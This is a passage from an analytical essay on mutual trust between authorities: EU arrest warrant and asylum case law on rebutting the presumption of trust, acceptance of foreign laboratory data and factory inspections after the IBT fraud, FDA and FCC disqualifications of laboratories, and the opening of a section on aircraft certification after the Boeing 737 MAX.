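Most borders inside the EU have no routine checks, so a suspect can easily leave the country. Extradition between member states used to take about a year and often needed a minister's approval. The European arrest warrant, which member states agreed on in 2002, replaced it with a direct procedure between judicial authorities. The procedure is based on mutual recognition, under which one country's court gives effect to another's decision.

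The court that receives the warrant (the executing court) should decide within 10 days if the person consents to surrender, and otherwise within 60 days of the arrest, with a possible extension of 30 days. In 2023 these decisions took on average about 20 days with consent and 60 days without, according to the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025). Few courts could meet such short deadlines if they had to investigate the other country's prisons and judges each time.

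Asylum law depends on a similar presumption. Under the Dublin rules, one state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the state where the person first entered the EU. Other states may send the applicant there, and they presume he or she will receive a fair hearing and decent living conditions.

States earned this trust by joining the EU and committing themselves to its values, not through a record of inspections. *The Court of Justice of the European Union's Mutual Trust Journey* (Willems, 2019) traces the presumption of trust in criminal law to the 2003 judgment in Gözütok and Brügge. Two men had each paid a settlement to prosecutors in one country and then faced charges in another over the same facts. The Court of Justice held that the settlements barred a second prosecution. It reasoned that the rule against double prosecution necessarily implied that member states trusted each other's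 criminal justice systems, even where their own law would have produced a different result.

Practitioners interviewed for a 2009 study, which Willems cites, were less confident, and the study concluded that trust "was simply assumed to exist". The assumption was especially weak for prisons, because member states have long resisted common standards on detention conditions. When a court trusted another country's prisons, there were often no shared rules to check them against.

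### How the presumption became rebuttable

The first serious challenge came from asylum law. In M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece, an Afghan man had entered the EU through Greece and applied for asylum in Belgium, which sent him back to Greece in 2009. The Greek authorities detained him in squalid conditions, and after his release he had to live in a park in Athens. Belgium argued that it could rely on Greece to meet its obligations. In January 2011 the Strasbourg court found that both countries had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, Greece by how it treated him and Belgium by sending him there.

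Belgium lost because it had enough warning about the Greek asylum system. Many published reports had described the system's condition, and the UN refugee agency had written to the Belgian government asking it to stop the transfers. The court held that Belgium should have checked how Greece applied its asylum law in practice instead of assuming there was no problem. It added that a risk to one person is no less individual because many others face it too.

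The Court of Justice followed in December 2011 with N.S., which also concerned transfers to Greece. It held that EU law does not allow a conclusive presumption that the responsible state respects fundamental rights. A state must not transfer an asylum seeker if it "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies that create a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. Minor breaches of asylum law do not bar a transfer. A state that stops a transfer must look for another responsible state, and must examine the claim itself if the search takes unreasonably long.

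The Court of Justice took longer to allow an exception for arrest warrants. The law on European arrest warrants lists the grounds on which a court may refuse surrender, and a risk to fundamental rights is not among them. But Article 1(3) says that the law does not change the duty to respect fundamental rights, and the Court used that article to create an exception in Aranyosi and Căldăraru in April 2016. Hungary wanted Pál Aranyosi for trial over two burglaries, and Romania wanted Robert Căldăraru to serve 20 months for driving without a licence. A court in Bremen had to decide whether to surrender them, and the European Court of Human Rights had condemned Hungarian and Romanian prisons in several judgments. The Court of Justice held that the Bremen court had to examine the risk to each man and could end the surrender procedure if that risk was not ruled out.

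In July 2018 the LM judgment extended the exception to cover risks to the right to a fair trial. Poland had asked Ireland to surrender Artur Celmer for trial on drug charges. The European Commission had formally warned that changes to Poland's courts threatened the rule of law, and the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could still surrender him. The Court of Justice answered that a real risk of trial by a court that was not independent could justify refusal, but only after the Irish judge had examined Celmer's own case.

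### The two-step test

The executing court first asks whether the other country has *systemic or generalised deficiencies* in protecting the right at stake. It then asks whether there are substantial grounds for believing that this particular person would face a real risk because of those deficiencies. If there are no such grounds, the court must surrender the person even if the deficiencies are serious.

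Evidence at step one must be objective, reliable, specific and properly updated. It may come from judgments of international courts or the issuing country's own courts, or from reports by bodies of the Council of Europe or the United Nations. A general claim that a country has bad prisons is not specific, and an inspection report from before a major renovation is out of date. In Aranyosi, the Court of Justice's test for systemic deficiencies included those that affect only certain groups of people or certain places of detention, so one notorious prison can be enough.

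In step two, if the concern is detention conditions, the court considers only the prisons where the issuing country is likely to hold the person, including for a short time on arrival. If the concern is a fair trial, it considers the person's situation, the alleged offence and the circumstances behind the warrant, such as public statements by officials about the case.

The person opposing surrender has the burden of proof, as Mancano notes, but does not have to collect all the evidence. Once step one is satisfied, the executing court must ask the issuing authorities for the information it needs, and it may set a deadline. If the issuing court gives or endorses an assurance about the prison, the executing court must rely on it unless there are specific signs that the assurance is wrong. Without an adequate answer, the executing court postpones its decision. If it still cannot rule out the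 risk within a reasonable time, it must refuse surrender. It may not weigh a real risk of inhuman treatment against the benefits of smooth cooperation.

The law on requests for information also covers ordinary gaps in a warrant. In 2023, member states reported 36 refusals that were made because requested information never arrived, 22 of them in Czechia. The European Commission counts these separately from refusals on fundamental-rights grounds, although a refusal over an unanswered question about a prison could in principle be counted as either.

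The presumption does not extend to warrants from the United Kingdom, because the country no longer belongs to the EU. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies conditions for executing British arrest warrants post-Brexit* reports that a court asked to execute such a warrant must independently examine any risk that the wanted person alleges. It may refuse surrender if reliable and detailed evidence establishes the risk. The person does not first have to show that British prisons or courts have systemic deficiencies.

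### One request, from arrest to decision

Suppose a court in Country A has sentenced a man to three years for burglary. He has moved to Country B, where police arrest him on 1 March under A's warrant. He does not consent to surrender, so B's court should decide by 30 April, or by 30 May with the extension.

His lawyer submits three documents about A's prisons. The first, a six-year-old newspaper article, is too old to count for much. The second is a Strasbourg judgment from last year that found severe overcrowding in several of A's prisons. The third is a recent report by the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which found that 35% of prisoners in the places it visited had less than 3 square metres each. The judgment and the report are enough for step one, but they do not show where this man would be held, and the other 65% of prisoners in those places had at least that much space.

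B's court therefore asks A which prisons would hold him, how many people share each cell, how large the cells are without the toilet, and how many hours a day prisoners spend outside them. It wants an answer by 31 March. The decision depends on what A replies:

- **A detailed assurance.** A's court confirms that he would spend three weeks in a reception prison, where four people share 13 square metres (3.25 each), and the rest of his sentence where five share 20 square metres (4 each). The reception cells are small enough that B's court must also look at ventilation, hygiene and time outdoors. If those are acceptable and nothing suggests that the reply is false, B surrenders him.
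- **A detailed but damaging answer.** In the second prison, six people share 15 square metres, or 2.5 each. Under the case law, less than 3 square metres creates a strong presumption of inhuman or degrading treatment. A could rebut it by showing, among other things, that the shortage would be short, occasional and minor. Most of a three-year sentence is none of these, so B refuses.
- **A general promise.** A says that the man's detention will meet European standards but names no prison. B's court asks again and sets a final deadline. If A still does not answer the questions, B cannot rule out the risk and refuses.

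A court that accepts an inadequate answer from another country can put its own country in breach of human rights law. In Bivolaru and Moldovan v France (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that France had violated the ban on inhuman treatment by surrendering Moldovan to Romania. The French court had evidence that the prison where he was to serve his sentence was overcrowded, and Romania's replies suggested he would have less than 3 square metres of space.

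### Whether the deficiency has to be systemic

Step one excludes some people who face a real danger. Suppose a prison is generally decent, but a gang there has threatened to kill one prisoner and the guards have ignored his complaints. On a strict reading of the test, a foreign court with good evidence of the threat would still have to surrender him, because the failure affects nobody else.

The Strasbourg court does not require a systemic deficiency. In Tarakhel v Switzerland, decided six weeks before Opinion 2/13, Switzerland wanted to send an Afghan couple and their six children to Italy under the Dublin rules. The court found that conditions in Italy were not comparable to those in Greece at the time of M.S.S. and did not justify stopping all transfers. But it had serious doubts about the places available, and children are especially vulnerable. Switzerland therefore needed an individual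 guarantee from Italy that the family would stay together in accommodation suited to the children's ages. Earlier in 2014, Britain's Supreme Court had similarly held that the test was whether the person faced a real risk, whatever its source.

The Court of Justice moved partly in the same direction in C.K. v Slovenia in 2017. Slovenia wanted to transfer a Syrian asylum seeker, her husband and their baby to Croatia. Nobody had shown systemic deficiencies there, but doctors feared that the move would worsen the woman's severe postnatal psychiatric problems. The Court held that a transfer is itself inhuman treatment if it creates a real and proven risk of significant and permanent damage to a person's health. Slovenia had to remove serious doubts about that risk, for example by arranging medical care for the journey, or suspend the transfer. In 2023 the Court applied similar reasoning to a seriously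 ill man wanted under an arrest warrant.

Critics of the systemic requirement often cite C.K. and Tarakhel together, but Tarakhel is the better evidence that an individual risk can matter without a systemic failure. In C.K. the danger came from moving a sick woman, so the Court could protect her without doubting that Croatia respected fundamental rights. Tarakhel concerned what would happen to the family in Italy, which is what the presumption covers.

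After LM, the German legal scholar Mattias Wendel defended the requirement as part of a federal division of responsibility between states. An isolated breach is mainly for the issuing state's own courts to correct, because they have the file and the power to order a remedy. A court abroad has a reason to intervene when failures are so widespread that it can no longer count on those remedies. Without such a threshold, any surrender hearing could become a review of another country's justice system, and courts across the 27 member states could reach different conclusions about it.

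The Court of Justice has kept the requirement for most fair-trial claims. Spain sought the surrender of Lluís Puig, a former Catalan minister living in Belgium, over the 2017 independence referendum. The Belgian courts refused because they doubted that the Spanish Supreme Court had jurisdiction over him. In Puig Gordi (2023), the Court held that Belgium could not refuse on this ground without first finding systemic or generalised deficiencies, or deficiencies affecting an identifiable group to which he belonged.

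Wendel's argument works well for legal errors that an appeal can correct, such as a mistake about jurisdiction, but less well for physical harm, because a court in the issuing state cannot undo an assault in prison. Since the Court already accepts deficiencies limited to one prison or one group as sufficient, dropping the requirement when the risk is physical harm would add few cases.

### Whether anyone can satisfy step two

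Step two is much harder to satisfy for someone who fears a biased judge than for a prisoner, who can use measurements. There is rarely evidence of bias before the trial, and a person wanted for trial usually does not know who the judge will be. Any assurance about independence would also have to come from the legal system whose independence is in doubt.

The Irish High Court raised this problem when it referred LM, asking whether a person still had to show an individual risk once a country's whole system no longer respected the rule of law. It suggested that requiring this was unrealistic. The Court of Justice still required step two. In November 2018 the Irish judge found that the deficiencies in Poland were serious but that Celmer had not shown a real risk of an unfair trial in his own case, which was an ordinary drug prosecution. She ordered his surrender, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld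 her decision a year later.

The Court of Justice confirmed this approach in L and P (2020). A Dutch court had asked whether it could stop treating Polish courts as valid issuers of arrest warrants. The Court answered that it could not, because even systemic deficiencies in judicial independence do not affect every judge. The Dutch court still had to examine each case.

One reason for this strictness is that the preamble to the arrest warrant law allows states to suspend the system for a whole country only after a formal finding that the country has seriously and persistently breached EU values. If courts could refuse warrants on systemic evidence alone, each court could in effect suspend the system by itself. Mancano points out that the formal procedure has proved nearly impossible to complete, even over Poland's judiciary. It requires unanimity among the other governments, so one ally can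 block it.

Step two therefore protects an honest Polish judge from undeserved distrust, but it also lets a country keep almost the full benefit of the presumption after serious damage to its courts. The objection is convincing for judicial independence, where neither the executing court nor the wanted person can easily get the evidence the test requires. It is weaker for prisons, because the executing court can ask precise questions and refuse if it gets no answer.

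One country's refusal to surrender someone does not bind courts elsewhere. In Breian (2024), a French court had refused to surrender a man to Romania, which sought him again when he was found in Malta. The Court of Justice held that the Maltese court had to consider the French court's reasons but did not have to refuse as well. The European Judicial Network's *New CJEU Decision* reports that member states similarly need not recognise each other's refusals to extradite people to countries outside the EU.

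### What happens to the sentence after a refusal

Until recently, a successful challenge could leave a convicted person free. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 4 June 2026 in Rugu and Aucroix. Romania had asked Belgium to hand over a Romanian living there to serve a four-year sentence, and Greece had asked it to hand over a Belgian to serve five years. Belgian appeal courts refused both requests because of prison conditions. One ordered the sentence to be served in Belgium, but the other did not consider doing so. Belgium's highest criminal court asked whether Belgium could or must enforce the sentences itself.

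According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A Member State that refuses to execute a European arrest warrant* (2026), Belgium must take all possible steps to enforce the sentences. It must ask Romania and Greece for the judgments on its own initiative, then try to enforce them under a separate EU law on transferring prisoners. The convicted person must normally consent to such a transfer, but his consent isn't needed if he appears to have left the country to escape the sentence.

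The man in the burglary example would therefore not go free if Country A gave no assurance about its prisons. Country B would have to request A's judgment and try to have him serve the three years in one of its own prisons.

This solution requires Belgium to distrust Romania's prisons while still trusting its criminal courts. Sandri, in *Re-engineering Mutual Trust*, describes this as separating trust in one function of a justice system from trust in another. She finds it reasonable on these facts, since neither man had challenged the fairness of his trial and serving the sentence in Belgium removes the risk that led to the refusal. But the Court stated the duty in general terms, and the duty is poorly suited to cases where the conviction itself is suspect. If a court refuses surrender because the convicting judges were not independent, enforcing the sentence in its own country would repeat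 the violation. A similar difficulty may arise in Tagu, a pending case on whether a court may refuse surrender because the sentence is manifestly disproportionate.

The judgment also does not help people wanted for trial, like Aranyosi and Celmer, because they have no sentence to serve. In 2023, in the member states that recorded why warrants were issued, about 44% were for prosecution.

Belgium's duty also depends on the other country's cooperation. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed requiring the refusing state to enforce the sentence. eucrim's *ECJ*, a note on the judgment, considers the Court more lenient because it requires Belgium only to seek enforcement actively. Romania and Greece may decline to send the judgments, although they must consider that refusing would leave the convicted person unpunished. Sandri objects that this relies on the good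 faith of a state whose compliance is already in doubt, with no deadline and little prospect of a sanction. But Romania and Greece want these men to serve their sentences, so they have a reason to cooperate, even if sending the judgment means accepting a finding against their prisons.

### Are refusals still exceptional?

Sandri argues that refusals over detention conditions are no longer exceptional and have become a standing feature of cooperation between courts. She gives no figures. The European Commission publishes annual totals for refusals on all fundamental-rights grounds, including fair trial and family life:

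| Year | Surrender proceedings | Refusals on fundamental-rights grounds | Of these, in Germany | In all other reporting states | Share of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,737 | 86 | 64 | 22 | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 8,098 | 59 | 35 | 24 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 7,330 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 0.5% |

In 2023 courts refused surrender on these grounds about once in every 188 proceedings. These cases made up under 4% of the 1,054 refusals that year. The most common ground, with 408 cases, was that the executing state would enforce the sentence itself because the person lived there or was a national.

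The total fell by more than half in two years, but almost all of the fall was in Germany, and the number hardly changed in the other reporting states. The figures do not show whether German courts became more trusting, received better assurances or had fewer difficult cases. They are also incomplete, because the reporting states differ from year to year and some did not answer every question.

The trend may have turned in 2024, when there were more refusals on fundamental-rights grounds than in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information on the practical operation* (2026). But a larger share of proceedings ended in surrender that year, so the increase does not point to a general loss of trust.

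Refusals on these grounds are therefore still rare, and Sandri's claim is wrong if "exceptional" means infrequent. But she is right that they recur every year and that courts now need settled rules for them. The totals also understate how often courts have doubts. They omit cases in which a court asked about a prison, received a satisfactory answer and surrendered the person, and cases in which it avoided the question by having the sentence served in its own country.

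The average may also hide large differences between issuing states, because the totals group refusals by the country that refused the warrant, not the one that issued it. If most of the 39 refusals in 2023 concerned two or three countries with overcrowded prisons, the refusal rate for their warrants would be several times the EU average.

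## Accepting other countries' medicine inspections and laboratory data

European courts must trust each other because their countries belong to the same union. Regulators of medicines and chemicals, however, usually look at how another country supervises its laboratories and runs its inspections before they accept its laboratory data or factory inspection reports. This caution dates partly from the 1970s, when American regulators discovered that the country's largest private testing laboratory had been making up results.

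### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. Those companies submitted the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, or to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides. The agencies relied on the reports without repeating the tests. IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of those done by private American laboratories.

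In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA investigator, examined an IBT study of naproxen, a painkiller made by Syntex. His aide had pulled the study from the files after a whistleblower exposed problems at Syntex. The results struck Gross as unrealistic. His doubts about this one study led the FDA to inspect IBT's laboratory, although *Testing fraud* (2005), a background paper by IBT's client Monsanto, describes the inspection as routine. The FDA found that IBT's reports did not match its raw data.

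Inspectors at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete safety data and records that staff had invented, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training case from RQA, a professional body for research quality. Mice regularly drowned in their feeding troughs. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017) reports that their bodies decomposed so quickly that IBT had an abbreviation, TBD/TDA, for "too badly decomposed". A pathologist can't look for tumours in a rotted animal, so the decay destroyed the evidence that a long-term safety study is supposed to collect.

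The federal indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, charged four men with mail fraud, wire fraud and making false statements to the government. A jury convicted three in 1983. One of the three, Paul Wright, had been a toxicologist at Monsanto before IBT hired him in 1971 to oversee tests of Monsanto's chemicals. He later returned to Monsanto.

The EPA ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide registration. Of the 867 studies re-examined, 618 (71%) are usually reported as invalid. According to the Center for Media and Democracy, a campaign group, EPA officials privately put the share of invalid, fraudulent or nonexistent data at about 80%. The 867 studies were about 4% of IBT's output, and the share of invalid studies in the rest is unknown.

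The EPA mostly left already approved products on sale while their makers replaced the invalid studies, though it could have withdrawn the products until new tests were done. Monsanto, for example, repeated all its toxicology studies of the weedkiller Roundup after the audit found some of them invalid. An invalid study doesn't show that a product is harmful, and withdrawing many pesticides at once would have hurt farmers. But a lifetime study in rats takes about two years, so people went on using some products for years without valid evidence that they were safe.

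The FDA made a similar choice decades later, after discovering misconduct at Cetero Research, a company that tested medicines for manufacturers. It twice told drug makers to repeat, reanalyse or audit Cetero's tests. Almost three years after the discovery, it had received the required submissions for only 53 drugs, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. Some companies missed the deadlines, and others withdrew their drugs instead of re-testing them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) pulled seven Cetero-tested medicines from the market. The FDA mostly let patients bear the risk until new data arrived, while the EMA put more of the cost on the manufacturers.

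### Inspecting the inspectors

The IBT scandal led to new laws on how laboratories must work. The FDA issued its rules in 1978. In 1981, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an international version called the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD (2015) defines Good Laboratory Practice as a managerial quality control system that covers how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records and reports safety studies that don't involve human subjects. A laboratory must write a plan before a study begins, put one named scientist in charge, have independent staff check the work, and keep the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

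In the same year, OECD governments agreed to accept each other's safety data on chemicals, under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. According to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), the data are accepted on condition that the laboratory followed both Good Laboratory Practice and the OECD's Test Guidelines, which are common methods for particular tests. A 1989 agreement set the framework for governments to recognise each other's checks on laboratories.

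Suppose a company tests a new weedkiller on rats at a laboratory in India and wants to sell it in Germany and Japan. The laboratory follows the OECD guideline for that kind of study, and India's government inspects the laboratory for compliance with Good Laboratory Practice. Inspectors from other participating countries visit India about once a decade to examine how well its inspection programme works. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* calls these visits on-site evaluations. Germany and Japan must then accept the study and cannot require the company to repeat it.

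A country that accepts the data can still reject the product. The German authority may read the Indian study and conclude that the weedkiller is too dangerous, even if Japan approves it. If it has good reason to doubt the study, it can ask the Indian inspectorate about the laboratory's compliance, including how it conducted that study. The inspectorate is better placed to answer because the laboratory and its records are in India.

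All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year, and it also reduces the number of animals used in tests. A new country first joins provisionally. It must accept other countries' data while it builds its own inspection programme, but they don't have to accept its data until the programme passes an OECD evaluation.

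Good Laboratory Practice makes a study traceable, but a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed experiment, so the system also needs the Test Guidelines. The rules haven't ended fraud. Monsanto's background paper also covers Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that falsified pesticide residue tests years after the rules were introduced. Inspectors visit from time to time and audit a selection of studies, so a careful forger may go undetected for some time. Unlike in the IBT era, a suspicious inspector has raw records to compare with the report, and missing records are themselves a reason for doubt.

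### Recognising each other's factory inspections

The European Union and the United States have a narrower agreement on medicine factories. Inspectors check that a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as cleanliness, equipment and record-keeping that are meant to make every batch of a medicine the same. Before the agreement, European and American inspectors could each visit a European factory that exported to the United States and check much the same things.

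The first attempt to stop this duplication failed. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with an annex on medicines, but never fully implemented the annex. They amended it in 2017, and this time each side checked the other's competence. The EU assessed the FDA and confirmed in June 2017 that the agency could inspect to an equivalent standard. The FDA had more to do because each EU country has its own inspectorate, and some have several. Its staff watched EU inspectorates audit one another and reviewed their laws, inspection reports and rules on conflicts of interest.

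The agreement took effect on 1 November 2017 with the inspectorates of seven of today's member states and the United Kingdom. Others followed in small groups. The FDA recognised Germany only in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Assessing all 28 countries took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. Veterinary medicines needed another round, although the FDA already knew all these countries' inspectorates from the round on human medicines. It recognised 16 countries for veterinary medicines in May 2023 and the rest three years later.

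In return for this work, EU authorities no longer repeat the FDA's inspections of American factories, and they expect the FDA not to repeat theirs. Inspectors can spend the time saved on factories elsewhere and on higher-risk sites, as EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* explains. European importers also had to retest each batch of American medicine on arrival until 11 July 2019, when the last country gained recognition. They must still verify that the medicine was made and tested in the United States, and each batch needs a certificate signed by the person who released it.

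The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from plasma, and it excludes blood, tissues and organs altogether. Since October 2025, the EU's national authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States. They decide case by case, according to risk, and may postpone inspections they would normally carry out while considering a medicine for approval.

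Either side may still inspect in the other's territory at any time, although both treat this as exceptional. *EU-FDA MRA*, a note from the industry training organisation ECA Academy, gives the example of inspections before the FDA approves a new drug. The annex lets an authority decline to rely on a particular inspection report, for instance if the report contains serious inconsistencies or the factory's products prove defective. Each side can also suspend its recognition of an inspectorate, giving reasons. Because the FDA recognised the national authorities one by one, it can stop relying on one country's inspectors without giving up the agreement with the rest.

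These terms make it much easier to act on doubts than the two-step test for European courts does. An FDA inspector who is worried about a French factory can inspect it. But if the FDA used this right often, the agreement would save very little.

### Two laboratories whose data the FDA stopped accepting

Medical device makers also rely on outside laboratories to test sterility, electrical safety, mechanical strength and biocompatibility (whether a material harms living tissue), and they send the results to the FDA. In Europe, private certification bodies review most such evidence.

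*FDA May Disqualify 2 Chinese Labs Over Unreliable Data, Lab Violations*, in The Epoch Times, reports that the FDA warned device makers in February 2024 to examine data from outside laboratories closely, after seeing what it called an "alarming" rise in unreliable data, often from laboratories in China and India. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH, which belongs to Soochow University. According to MLO's *FDA issues warning letters to two Chinese firms*, both had failed to accurately record and verify important research data and to properly identify their test animals, and one had not cared for its animals adequately. The laboratories had 15 working days to document corrections or face disqualification.

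At that stage the FDA had evidence of poor record-keeping, which could have been due to carelessness. It then analysed the data and concluded that both laboratories had in several instances copied results from another study or submitted falsified or otherwise invalid data. The FDA sent Mid-Link a warning letter in September, an unpublished letter on 30 December and another on 26 February 2025, which it made public in March (Mezher, 2025, *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data*).

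The FDA announced in its *Notifications on Data Integrity* that it would reject all data from all studies at each laboratory until the laboratory had adequately dealt with the problems. It had found fabrication in only "several instances", so some of the rejected studies may well be sound. But a copied result looks like a real one, so if a laboratory is willing to copy, nobody can tell from its reports which studies it actually ran. The FDA therefore treated the copying as evidence about the laboratory as a whole.

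The laboratories' customers bear much of the cost. Suppose a company used Mid-Link for a new catheter's biocompatibility tests and other laboratories for the rest. It can keep the other results, but it has to commission the biocompatibility tests again, even if Mid-Link carried them out honestly. Until it does, the FDA can't find the catheter "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and most new devices reach the American market through such a finding. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm that advises such companies, stresses that the decision affects every applicant that used Mid-Link. The FDA said in 2024 that some affected devices might already be on sale and that it would act where appropriate.

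A laboratory can regain the FDA's acceptance of its data, but it must show that its corrections are adequate, and the public notice sets no deadline or standard for this. The laboratory therefore has little idea of what it has to prove. The FDA also remains free to ask for more if the first corrections look superficial, which is reasonable after fabrication.

The FDA advises device makers to evaluate laboratories carefully and to verify all test results independently before submitting them. This advice is harder to follow, because taken literally it would require repeating every test, which would leave little reason to hire the first laboratory. In practice a company can visit the laboratory, compare the report with the raw data and repeat a few tests elsewhere. These checks won't reliably reveal that a laboratory copied its figures from a study it did for another client, because the company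 never sees that study. The FDA can compare the two studies because it receives submissions from both clients.

### Laboratories that lost recognition because of their owners

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, has refused laboratories for a different reason. Before most phones, cameras and other radio devices can go on sale in the United States, a laboratory recognised by the FCC must measure their emissions to check, among other things, that they won't interfere with other equipment. To be recognised, a laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence and impartiality, and reassessed at least every two years. Laboratories in China test about three-quarters of certified devices.

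In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule against laboratories linked to "prohibited entities", which include the Chinese government. The rule withdraws recognition from any laboratory that such an entity controls or in which it holds a stake of at least 10%. FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) justifies the rule by citing the "potential" of such owners to undermine the testing programme and national security. On 8 September, the day the rule took effect, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reports that five asked the FCC to reconsider, and that one claimed a German company really controlled it.

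The case of CTTL, a state-owned laboratory in Beijing, shows that a good record counts for little under this rule. CTTL had contributed to thousands of equipment certifications since 2007, and it argued that the FCC's action was political and "unsupported by any evidence relating to quality or technical competence". The FCC alleged no faulty tests in its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), issued on 12 February. It replied that CTTL had admitted its state ownership, which was all the rule required, and that the policy question had been settled when the FCC wrote the rule. The FCC withdrew recognition from three other laboratories that month, including a joint venture of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

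By June 2026 the FCC had refused or withdrawn recognition under the rule for 23 laboratories. Its withdrawal of recognition from a Shenzhen laboratory on 13 November went further than CTTL's in one respect, because the Chinese state held only a minority stake. SGS, a Swiss testing company, owned 85% of the laboratory, appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its general manager. A Chinese state-owned company held the other 15%. The laboratory argued that this company had no control over its operations, but the FCC replied that 15% was above the limit (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

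The FCC has also moved to withdraw recognition from a laboratory over proven errors. In March 2026 its engineers noticed that SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, had submitted identical test data for different products. The laboratory didn't dispute this, named 21 more affected products and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures". FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), dated 9 June, counts 33 false or incorrect reports among roughly 300 applications, about one in nine. The FCC provisionally found the conduct wilful and gave the laboratory 35 days to explain why it should keep its recognition.

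SLG-CPC held accreditation from an American body, and the FCC's case against it does not mention state ownership. The ownership rule would therefore not have caught the clearest example of false data in the programme. A comparison of reports revealed it, which is the same kind of evidence that the FDA used.

The FCC had earlier restricted laboratories according to who owned them, but on 29 October 2026 it voted to restrict them by location as well. From 1 December 2028 it will stop recognising any laboratory in a country that has no mutual recognition or similar trade agreement with the United States. The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* reported that laboratories in China tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones about 4%, which helps to explain the two-year transition. Because the rule depends on where the laboratory is, a company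 with headquarters in an approved place still can't test in mainland China. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) says the approved places include Hong Kong, although the American government counts Hong Kong as part of China when it lists foreign adversaries.

The FDA's and FCC's measures differ in which tests they exclude and in what a laboratory would have to change:

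| Laboratories | Reason | Tests excluded | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link and SDWH (FDA) | Copied, falsified or invalid data | All their studies, including past ones | The laboratory's own practices |
| CTTL, the SGS venture and others (FCC) | Ownership or control by a prohibited entity | Those performed after withdrawal | The laboratory's owners |
| All laboratories in mainland China (FCC, from December 2028) | No reciprocal agreement | Those for devices not yet authorised by then | Relations between the two governments, or the place of testing |

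There is a reasonable case for acting on a laboratory's ownership before anyone finds an error. An owner with a strong interest in the results may be able to hide errors, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, also points out that laboratories receive confidential information about products months before launch. An owner could misuse that information even if every measurement were accurate.

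However, the second argument concerns security, not the quality of the tests, and the FCC's treatment of older results suggests that security matters more to it. If the agency thought the Chinese government had been distorting CTTL's measurements, it would have reason to re-examine the thousands of certifications that relied on them. It left them in place and refused only later tests. Devices authorised before December 2028 will also keep their certification without re-testing. That saves manufacturers a great deal of money, but it fits poorly with the FCC's stated lack of confidence in the laboratories' integrity. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes New Geographic Limits On Equipment Testing* (2026) lists that lack of confidence among the reasons for the October rule, alongside the danger of concentrating so much testing in one country.

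A fixed ownership limit is quick to apply and hard to evade with promises about who controls a laboratory. It also excludes laboratories like the SGS venture, where there was little evidence of outside control. A manufacturer that used the venture now has to find another laboratory for its next product, although the FCC has given it no reason to doubt the venture's tests of its last one.

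## Aircraft certification before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer can usually replace a testing laboratory that loses recognition, but an aviation authority can't replace a foreign counterpart it no longer trusts. The designer's home country certifies an aircraft first and stays responsible for the design. For Boeing's aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied on the FAA for much of the work when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. EASA grounded the model and spent about 20 months conducting its own review of the parts of the design that were in doubt.

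### Three ways to accept a foreign approval

Under the aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States, the *certificating authority* approves a design first and the *validating authority* then approves it for its own territory. The sixth revision of the detailed rules, EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, provides three routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the validating authority does |
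|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repairs, many parts, and bigger changes that meet none of the criteria for a closer look and need no new certificate | Nothing, because the foreign approval counts as its own |
| Streamlined validation | Changes that meet none of those criteria but need a new or revised certificate | Issues the certificate within 15 working days, without technical review |
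| Technical validation | Designs that meet at least one of the criteria, and every new type of airliner | Reviews the points that met the criteria and relies on the first authority for the rest |

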